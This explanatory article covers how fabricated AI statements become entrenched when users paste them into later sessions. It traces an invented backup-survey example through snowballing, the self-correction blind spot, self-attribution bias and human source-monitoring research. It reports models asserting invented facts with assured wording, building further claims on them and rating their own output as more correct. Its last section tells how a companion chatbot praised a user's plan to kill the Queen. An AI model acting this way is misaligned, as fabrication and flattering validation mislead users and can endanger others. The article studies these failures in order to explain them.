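# How fabricated AI output becomes entrenched when users paste it into later sessions

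## What happens when a model's invention is given back to it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the text before it. Most of what these models produce is sound, but they occasionally make a false statement that nothing in their sources supports, such as an invented quotation or study. This is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination.

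A fabrication may do little harm if it stays in the conversation where it arose. But fabrications often spread because people copy model output into notes, reports and emails. Some of that text later goes back into a model, which treats it like any other input. This return is called re-entry. It can lead to entrenchment, which means that people or models accept the false statement more readily, or have more trouble removing it, although nobody has found new evidence for it.

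### Where fabrications come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of text. Spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model that has not met a particular birthday often enough has nothing to work it out from. For a model fresh from pretraining, they derive a floor under the error rate:

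error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the share of statements that the model's probabilities would misclassify, given an even mix of true and false ones. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements that sound plausible, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is close to zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones (m close to one half) will therefore get nearly all of them wrong. A related result is that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should fabricate on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

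Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a guess might earn a point and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know".

The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the most advanced models still fabricate on simple factual questions when they work without search tools. Developers could suppress all low-confidence answers, but a model's confidence only roughly separates right answers from wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25 percent to 5 percent also meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. Companies are often unwilling to lose that many correct answers, so fabrications keep reaching users, typically in the same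 assured wording as everything else.

### Sessions, context and roles

A session is one conversation with a model. It feels continuous to the user, but the model's parameters do not change as people talk to it, and the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's *conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default, in which the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next word.

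Both companies now offer to store the conversation so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI charges for it again at each reply. A new session begins without that text. If a model fabricated something on Monday, it has no record of this on Thursday unless something brings the words back. One way this happens is retrieval, in which software searches documents or saved notes and places the results in the context.

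Each message in the context is labelled with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the maker of the application, user, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search. The roles determine whose instructions prevail in a conflict, but they are weak evidence of who wrote a message, since the application sets them and may set them wrongly. Developers can write assistant messages by hand, and OpenAI's technical reference describes messages in that role only as "presumed to have been generated by the model". The user role is also used for data of all kinds, so a contract, a colleague's email and a paragraph that a model wrote last week can all arrive as user text.

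A single user message may have no labels separating pasted text from the user's own words, and models can confuse the two. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, a 2026 study, had 20 models edit a pasted text that was followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. Every model worked the remark into the edited text in some cases, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. One turned "I barely slept last night" into a sleepless night in the revised post. An explicit boundary between the two parts cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 19 to 2 percent. The study did not measure the opposite mistake, in which a model takes pasted text for the user's own knowledge, which matters more for fabrications.

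### An example: the backup policy

In this made-up example, the owner of a small IT company asks an assistant for help with a proposal on two different days.

| Moment | Words that reach the model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first request | "Write a paragraph on why small firms lose data." | User |
| Monday, next request | The first request; the reply, with the sentence "A recent survey found that 62 percent of small firms have no backup policy"; the new request | User, assistant, user |
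| Tuesday, outside any session | None. The owner types into a notes file: "62% of small firms have no backup policy (survey)" | None |
| Thursday, new session | "Draft the introduction to my proposal from these notes: 62% of small firms have no backup policy (survey)" | User |

The survey does not exist. On Monday, the sentence about it appeared under the assistant label, after a request that had supplied no survey, so anyone reading the transcript could see that the model had produced it. Even then it could lead to more errors, because models tend to produce further false statements that fit an earlier one, an effect known as snowballing. On Thursday, the model receives the sentence without that label, and it looks like the owner's own research.

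The notes also don't show how strongly the model favored that number. When it reached the figure, it assigned a probability to many possible continuations, and 62 may have been only slightly more likely than 58 or 47. On Monday the owner could have got some idea of this by asking the same question again in a fresh session, as with the three birthdays. Yona and colleagues define a model's uncertainty this way, by how likely it is to give conflicting answers. On Thursday the same check will probably mislead, because the number is now in the context and the model can copy it. Ten attempts may well all return 62.

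Nobody checked the claim, but the notes file holds checked and unchecked facts side by side, and the word "survey" in brackets suggests that somebody has seen a survey. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, opens with an automated version of the same story. An AI agent concludes from a half-finished thread that a customer is on the enterprise plan and saves the conclusion unchecked. Four days later, a new session looks the customer up and gets the note back. Bronder writes that "only the packaging changed": the note now has a record number and a timestamp.

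### Five routes back

A fabrication can re-enter a model's context, or the model itself, by five routes.

- Pasting: a user copies text from one session into another, directly or by way of notes.
- Memory features: software saves short entries from one session and supplies them to the model in later ones, often without any action by the user.
- Shared documents: a fabrication sits in a team's files, and retrieval places it in the context of a colleague who never saw the session it came from.
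- Publication: someone publishes the fabrication in an article, a court filing or a web page, and a model later finds it through search.
- Training data: developers train a later model on text that contains the fabrication, which may then surface with nothing in the context to prompt it.

Pasting takes little effort. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people planned a trip with a chatbot's help, and those who relied on it most copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, usually a whole paragraph at a time. Less reliant users did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Revising gives users a chance to notice a false figure, though rewording it without checking would only make its origin harder to trace.

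*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 31.1 percent of quality-filtered web text from August 2026 is AI-generated. The estimate doesn't measure fabrication, and most of that text may be accurate. Fabrications can also reach a model's parameters without passing through the web. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorize fabrications they produce during post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Repeated training on model output can also make later models' output worse and less varied, an effect researchers call model collapse.

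### Measuring entrenchment

"Entrenched" is a vague word, but three measures cover most of what the evidence can address: how often people or models accept the false statement, whether anyone can still trace its origin, and how much work it takes to correct.

Acceptance is the easiest to measure, provided there is a comparison without the false statement. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. With no record naming the item, the model gave a wrong code in 0 of 24 trials. When a tool result supplied a false record, it adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When another version of the test announced the record in advance and gave it as plain text, the model adopted the code in all 60 trials. This was understandable, because the instructions told the model to treat the records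 as available context and it had no other information about the code. But the owner's 62 percent puts a model in much the same position, with one figure in the context and nothing to compare it with. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable checking tool. It used the tool every time and adopted no false code in 96 trials. The setup differed in other ways too, so the run does not isolate the effect of checking, but it suggests that acceptance depends heavily on whether the model has a way to check.

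Tracing a text to its origin has become easier in one respect. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. The models averaged 82.1 percent on texts of about 100 words and did worse on longer ones, while answering "no" every time would have scored 90 percent. A year later, on a different task, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the right company for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Naming the exact model remains very hard. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Those texts were also whole stories, news articles and opinion pieces, whereas the line in the owner's notes is nine words long and the owner typed it.

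Text can keep a fainter trace of its origin after it is pasted. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words while it processes different texts. Large open-weight models spread it less widely over their own text than over text from other models, even when the text was labeled as the user's. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models and largest in those of about 70 billion parameters. It is a statistical difference across full replies that users cannot see, and there is little reason to expect it to identify a reworded sentence. Knowing that a model wrote the 62 percent line also would not show whether anyone had since found a survey to support it.

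The work of correction is harder to quantify. It includes finding every copy, persuading whoever relies on the statement, and making sure that the correction lasts. *MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical AI models, found that explicit contradiction does not reliably stop a model from carrying an unsupported claim into later turns. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), a small survey of 17 people, 12 said that they copy their earlier prompt, change it and send it again, while four start a new session. A new session clears a fabrication out of the context, but in the backup example it would achieve nothing, because the owner would paste the same notes. Invented sources add a further difficulty, because nobody can read and criticize a survey that does not exist. The only way to refute it is to search for it and fail to find it.

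The three quantities need not move together. A model may reject a well-known fabrication every time while hundreds of documents still repeat it.

Most experiments test one step of this chain. Bronder states that the color-code studies do not test working memory systems, document stores or agents. The trip-planning study records what people copy, but not what happens when the text reaches another model. Evidence from systems in daily use comes closer to covering the whole process, but there is much less of it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an account of failures in one working agent system, traces all four of its documented fabrication incidents to bad material in the context. Some of that material was error logs and old alerts, which a model did not invent. Summaries carried over from earlier days without any mark of their origin are closer to a model's inventions being given back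 to it. The account of entrenchment therefore has to combine separate experiments, and their rates cannot simply be multiplied together because each was measured on particular models and a particular task.

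## How a model builds on false statements in its own output

A model rarely stops after making a false statement, and what it writes next is usually consistent with that statement. In the backup example, the model guessed the 62 percent figure in the middle of a sentence, but by the time the owner read it, the figure was part of a finished paragraph.

### From a guess to a finished paragraph

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software draws each token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the context, where it influences every later draw.

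Suppose that on Monday the model gave similar probabilities to "Many small firms" and "A recent survey" as the start of a sentence, and happened to sample "A recent survey". Nothing in the text was false yet, but a sentence with that opening has to report a finding, usually with a number, so the model produced 62 percent. The next sentence might add that most of these firms blamed the cost, and the one after might compare the figure with an earlier year. Each continuation is reasonable given the preceding text but has no support outside it.

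The model cannot delete a token it has generated, so it can correct a false statement only by retracting it afterwards. Ordinary prose contains few such retractions, since writers rarely cite a survey and then admit in the next sentence that it doesn't exist. Continuations that agree with the false statement therefore tend to be more probable than continuations that retract it. The reader then sees several sentences that support one another, which would normally make them more credible, but they all derive from the same sampled statement.

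Elaboration also makes the error harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false facts through a chain of four AI agents, each working on the previous one's text. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points between the first stage, where the error was a bare number, and the last, where it had become part of an edited conclusion. A check at the first handover caught 75.4 percent of the fabrications, because it could still match the numbers against reference values. The chain resembles a user working a pasted figure into a report, though it differs from one model finishing a reply.

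### The first demonstration

The word "snowballing" comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), who tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The right answer was the same throughout each set, so a wrong answer needed a specific false claim to support it, such as a factorization of a prime number or a flight that wasn't on the list.

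The questions exploited a weakness. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and problems like the prime numbers and the flights take more steps than fit into one. Yet GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67 percent of the time and ChatGPT 98.40 percent, so the answer came before any working. ChatGPT was right on 39.87 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on only 16.6 percent. Asked about 9,677, which is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not and offered 13 × 745 as the factorization. (That product is 9,685.)

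Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for example whether 13 was a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT identified 67.37 percent of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87.03 percent. In these cases the model had the information to avoid the claim but produced it because the claim fitted an answer already in the text.

The error rates don't show how often models err in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that would trip up the models. Every claim in the second stage was also false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well. And it is much easier to answer a direct question about one factor correctly than to continue correctly from a page of notes.

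Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10 percent on the prime number questions and 30 percent on the flight questions. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim in about 95 percent of cases. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which removes the trigger that Zhang and colleagues relied on, an opening "Yes" or "No". A biography or a market overview doesn't open that way, and its first false statement can come anywhere.

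### Snowballing in longer texts

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this more ordinary case. Open-weight models wrote long factual answers, and a checker based on Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed a supported one with how often it followed another unsupported one. The relative risk is the ratio of these two rates.

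| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one | Chance after an unsupported one | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

The largest of these models made the fewest unsupported claims in both columns of the table, which doesn't quite support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, one unsupported claim raised the chance of another by about 20 percentage points, regardless of size. The ratio kept rising because the rate of spontaneous fabrication, shown in the first column, fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Larger models therefore start fewer runs of unsupported claims, though those runs differ more from the rest of their text.

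The table covers only answers that contain both kinds of claim. This excludes answers that are wrong throughout, which can happen on an obscure subject without one false claim causing the next. The control is partial, because a model may have learned about a singer's albums but nothing about her childhood. Neighboring claims about her childhood would then be wrong together even if none had caused another.

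To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model, token by token, with a stronger one, usually the largest in the same family. The comparison uses a disagreement variable:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here p_M(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x, and p_O(x) is the probability that the stronger model gives to it after the same text. A positive δ means that the model favors the token more than the stronger model does. Averaged over the tokens the model might draw, the square of δ splits into two parts:

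E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the squared bias, which comes from the average disagreement between the two models. The second is the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, and it measures how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens.

The backup example shows why it matters to separate bias from variance. If each opening is a single token, the model might give "Many small firms" and "A recent survey" 50 percent each, while the stronger model gives the first 80 percent and the second 20 percent. With natural logarithms, δ is then −0.47 for the first and 0.92 for the second. The average is 0.22, so the squared bias is 0.05, but the variance is 0.48. The two models nearly agree on average, but one draw leads to a harmless sentence and the other to a survey that the stronger model would probably not have mentioned. Once the model draws the second opening, the survey is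 a fixed premise and, in Chakrabarti's terms, the risk has turned into bias. Variance made up 31 percent of the squared disagreement in the 1.7-billion model and 49 percent in the 14-billion one.

A model's uncertainty, its entropy, enters this equation only through the bias, and Chakrabarti infers that the model cannot detect the risk. The algebra alone doesn't establish this. Calculating the bias also requires the stronger model, and entropy might still happen to rise and fall with the risk. The measurements are more persuasive. Entropy and the spread of the disagreement both jumped at the first unsupported claim in an answer, but entropy lost half of its rise in less than one token, while the spread took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. The model soon looked confident again, while its probabilities still diverged from the stronger model's. But four or five tokens are only a few words, which seems too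 short to explain an error several sentences later.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. The stronger model ran alongside, and wherever the two diverged too far, the software adjusted the next-token probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. When the software made this adjustment only between one unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second fabrications. This is better evidence of a causal chain than the table, but it isn't a practical remedy. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling because the method needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone who has that model could let it write the answer.

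The results also show a weakness in semantic entropy, a detection method that samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning, much as the owner might repeat a question in a fresh session. Within a run of unsupported claims, its warning signal was 28 to 34 percent weaker on the later claims than on the first, and there were almost four times as many later claims (10,900 against 2,858). Someone testing the owner's paragraph by repeated questioning should therefore ask about the survey itself. The reasons that firms supposedly gave for having no backup policy depend on the survey, and the model may repeat them quite consistently once the survey is in the text.

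All of these models are open-weight, have at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. The relative-risk figures cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models differ in size and training, so the 1.71 is not an estimate for them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) offers some evidence of whether reasoning reduces the effect of earlier errors. Models kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected. However, this task is very different from writing about small firms, because the model could recompute each step from information in front of it.

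### The same error in two places

In all these experiments the error sits in the model's own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether that position matters. The test put an identical error in one of two places. In one version the error stood in the assistant's reply, and the model continued from there. In the other it stood in the user's message, and the model began a new reply. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of correction that goes missing when the error is in the model's own output:

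blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of zero means the error's position makes no difference, and a value of one means the model corrects the error only in the user's message. The average across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models in the test, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7 percent when the error was in its own reply, a difference that lack of knowledge can't explain.

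When Tsui added "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent on average. On school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, compared with 88.1 percent when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui traces the problem to training examples. In the common datasets that teach models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Two large datasets written by reasoning models have 30 and 170 such words in their typical examples, respectively. Training a small Llama model further on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76 percent, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot to begin with. This fits the earlier point that a model trained on few retractions is unlikely to write one.

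Tsui also isolated the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes an error in the assistant's reply from the same error in a user's message, then subtracted it while the model processed its own error. On the word problems, the small Llama model's accuracy rose from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8 percent. The pattern may reflect either the role label or the start of a new turn, because the two always changed together. Pasting text into a new session also changes both, so the distinction hardly matters here.

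A much more serious limit is that Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5 percent, and the models could usually correct them. When the test used errors that small models had made on their own, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them in a user's message. For factual errors, one model corrected 5.3 percent and another 10.8 percent. Many natural errors probably reflect something the model never learned, and moving the error to a user's message doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Stronger models may not do better with their remaining errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are deeper.

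Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state passes from one token to the next, and combine these steps into a single matrix. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue and indicates whether a disturbance grows or fades when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. Their theorem states that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. They report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2 percent for a Llama model, compared with 0.74 and 7.4 percent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

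The argument has a gap at the point most relevant here, because the proof treats an error in a user's message as a fixed token and a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state, although a token that the model has generated also comes back to it as a fixed token. The explanation of "Wait" fails too. According to the theory, a correcting word works if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but this is zero or negative whenever ρ is 1 or more, so the formula sets no real threshold in the cases where the theorem places the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous there, and their own calculation for "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, where by their theorem there is nothing to correct. They also, oddly, describe the size of their measured improvement as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers". Tsui's experiments are a better guide than this theory.

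### Moving the text into a user's message

If position matters, pasting should have one good effect, because it puts the fabrication in a user message, where models have been better at correcting errors. Some results on newer models are consistent with this. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models including GPT-5 tended to rate a piece of code as more correct when it appeared in their own turn than in a fresh user message, and that more reasoning did not reliably remove the difference.

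The closest test of the prediction is less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed each piece, either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session with only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalizes false alarms. The fresh session scored 28.6 percent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7 percent. The fresh session found 48 percent of the factual errors, and the single review in the original session found 50 percent. These figures leave out one run of the original-session review because Song could not verify its records.

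Song also asked for a review, whereas people who paste notes into a new session usually want a draft or a summary. When the user doesn't ask for a review, a false statement in the prompt can lead the model to make errors. In *PHRBench* (2026), which covers 18 models, false context lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with true context, and successful correction was rare.

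The benefit of moving text should therefore depend on the kind of error. If the owner's notes contained an incorrect sum, a model reading them on Thursday could recalculate it and might well object, even if the same model had passed over the mistake on Monday. A model can't check the invented survey this way, and by Thursday the notes have also lost the sentences that surrounded it, including any detail that a model might have recognized as wrong.

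## How users come to treat generated text as fact

When a chatbot has no memory feature, a fabrication usually reaches another private session because a person brings it there, as the owner did in the backup example. People do similar things every day, and psychologists studied parts of this behavior long before chatbots existed.

### How often people check

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, and most say they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes, including 13 percent who always did, and 24 percent said they checked rarely or never. Some in the latter group trusted the tool or used it only for unimportant things, and one said,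 "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." In a second survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0 percent said they always verify factual content, but only 51.6 percent said this about numbers.

Users appear less careful when their behavior is observed. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often users of several chatbots looked at the references in the answers. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 percent for hovering over a reference and 12 percent for clicking one. Users were still mostly satisfied. In the student chat logs behind *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), 25 of 1,674 user messages, or 1.5 percent, asked for verification. Both measures miss anyone who used a search engine instead, which Kelley's respondents reported as a common way of checking. People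 may also overstate in surveys how often they check, so the true rate is uncertain.

Whether users catch a fabrication depends a good deal on what prompts them to check. In Kelley's survey, 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, and Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may miss errors that are hard to spot. An invented survey with a plausible percentage is that kind of error. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 percent said that high stakes prompt them to double-check, but few people would consider the opening paragraph of a business proposal high-stakes.

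*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on their general tendency to verify, whatever the context. Participants who understood chatbots better did not check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they read.

### Forgetting where a statement came from

If nobody checks the claim on Monday, the owner might still remember on Thursday that it came from a chatbot. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) reviews earlier research and sets out the main theory of how people do this. According to the theory, a memory usually doesn't include a record of its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory does contain, such as sights, sounds, a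 place or the effort of working something out. They usually do this quickly and without much thought, but take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes an early experiment, from 1973, in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. Later they often remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had presumably inferred this and then mistaken the inference for part of the sentence. Such errors become more common when people are distracted while taking something in, when the possible sources resemble each other, and when there is little time to decide which source a memory came from. An owner who reads trade articles and chatbot replies in the same busy afternoon will probably have trouble remembering three days later which of them a claim came from.

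*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of memory after people had worked with a chatbot. The 184 participants came up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with the chatbot. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they had to copy text from it and could only delete words afterwards, which ensured that the idea came from the AI. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with sentences that weren't theirs. For each one they remembered, they said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with AI support.

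| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row is closest to the owner's notes, because a model supplied the content and a person put it into words. People scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they tended to credit themselves rather than merely forget the source. They were also nearly as confident as people who had worked alone, and no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

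Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people recalled the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognized. When people had to guess, they tended to answer "my own" for ideas and "AI" for sentences. Part of this difference may come from the test, which showed the sentences again but not the original ideas.

The experiment doesn't quite match the backup example. The ideas were proposals, which can be good or bad but not false in the way an invented survey is. The owner is also unlikely to remember conducting a survey, and would more probably remember reading about one. That mistake confuses the chatbot with another outside source, which the experiment didn't test. Zindulka and colleagues do suspect that people will find it harder to remember whether they did a search themselves if an AI did it for them, because they never visit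 the pages that would have left distinct memories. The participants also had no access to their old chats. The owner could reopen Monday's session, but only someone who already has doubts is likely to do so.

### What editing removes

Rewriting a text seems to make its origin harder to remember. Psychologists had already noticed this with other people's ideas. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead had groups produce ideas. Participants then imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, suggested improvements to another quarter and heard another quarter again. Perfect and Stark summarize research of this kind in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* and report that people later claim ideas as their own far more often if they have improved them than if they have imagined or reheard them. A common explanation is that improving an idea feels much like inventing it,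 so people later confuse the two.

The less reliant participants in the trip-planning study sometimes revised the text they had pasted. However, a user who changes only the wording may leave a claim unverified while feeling more strongly that they wrote it.

Editing also removes signs, such as style, that might have reminded the owner where the text came from. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided on a source, 58.2 percent mentioned the writing, for example its tone, its length or whether the spelling was British or American. These clues are lost when the owner rewrites a line in their own shorthand.

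Hedges may also be lost when users take notes. Suppose Monday's reply had put the figure at "around 62 percent" and advised the owner to confirm it before use. Someone taking notes would probably write "62%" and omit the advice, since notes are meant to keep only the content. The doubt would then be recorded only in the Monday session. This is an inference from how people take notes, and none of the experiments above measured how many hedges survive. But it would explain how a claim can become more certain when it is saved to a file, without anyone intending that.

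Finally, the notes don't record who wrote each line. This does little harm while the owner remembers, but after a week or so they may misremember, as the participants' answers showed.

### Why a repeated claim feels truer

By Thursday the owner has seen the 62 percent figure in the chatbot's reply, in the notes and now in a new draft. Repetition alone can make a statement seem more credible, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

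Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements that most college students were unlikely to know. Some statements appeared in all three sessions, which were held two weeks apart, and others appeared in only one. Participants became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the other statements stayed the same.

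The owner's figure fits these conditions well, since it is plausible and few people would know the real number. Each time the owner pastes the notes into a session, the reply is likely to repeat the figure and make it a little more familiar. The experiment shows that familiarity can raise belief without any new evidence, which is the user's part in entrenchment. However, it used isolated statements, and its participants had no reason to look anything up. It also can't show how much an extra encounter adds when the statement comes back inside a well-written paragraph.

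### Sharing a false belief with a chatbot

Chatbots also reply to users, and the conversation itself may affect what people believe. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) simulated a witness interview. Participants watched a video and then answered misleading questions about it, which in one condition came from a chatbot playing a police interviewer. The paper reports that the chatbot amplified false memories. The experiment followed earlier work by Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in the 1970s that details from an interviewer's questions can turn up later in a witness's memory of the event. The researchers in the 2024 study also planted the false details on purpose, so the result shows that a conversation can distort memory but gives little indication of how often chatbots do this by accident.

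In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that a person and a chatbot can sustain a false belief together. The argument builds on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can extend across a person and the tools they rely on. The best-known illustration is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it the way other people consult their memory. Some philosophers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler holds that how far a tool becomes part of someone's thinking depends on factors such as how accessible, trusted and personalized it is.

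Osler then gives Otto a chatbot that keeps his old conversations. When asked for his favorite places in New York, the chatbot includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, and Otto goes looking for a museum he "remembers". In Osler's view, the error is more than a piece of bad information because it has entered the process by which Otto remembers, and the delusion belongs to him and the chatbot together.

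The second part of the argument concerns false beliefs that start with the user. People often rely on others to confirm their sense of what is real, and Osler suggests that a chatbot's friendly, personal replies can do the same. The main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin and discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day 2021, he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler also cites Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness and reported becoming increasingly paranoid after long conversations with ChatGPT about whether the world is a simulation.

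These cases are alarming, but they are limited as evidence. The court record shows what the chatbot wrote to Chail, but nobody can know what he would have done without it. He also had psychosis, and Osler calls the suggestion that the chatbot's approval helped turn his belief into action speculative. Otto and his museum are a thought experiment. Whether a false belief belongs to one person or to a person and a chatbot together is a philosophical question that an experiment probably couldn't settle, because both descriptions fit the same behavior.

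Osler also makes a more practical claim, that chatbots often accept a user's account of the world and build on it. Osler points out that this holds even if one rejects distributed cognition. When Osler asked Claude how to recover a large inheritance that a mother was supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault, it treated the inheritance as real and offered solutions. The claim can be tested, and it applies directly to pasted notes. On Thursday the owner supplies the 62 percent and receives a confident paragraph based on it. The paragraph can easily feel like a second opinion, although neither the owner nor the model has looked for the survey.

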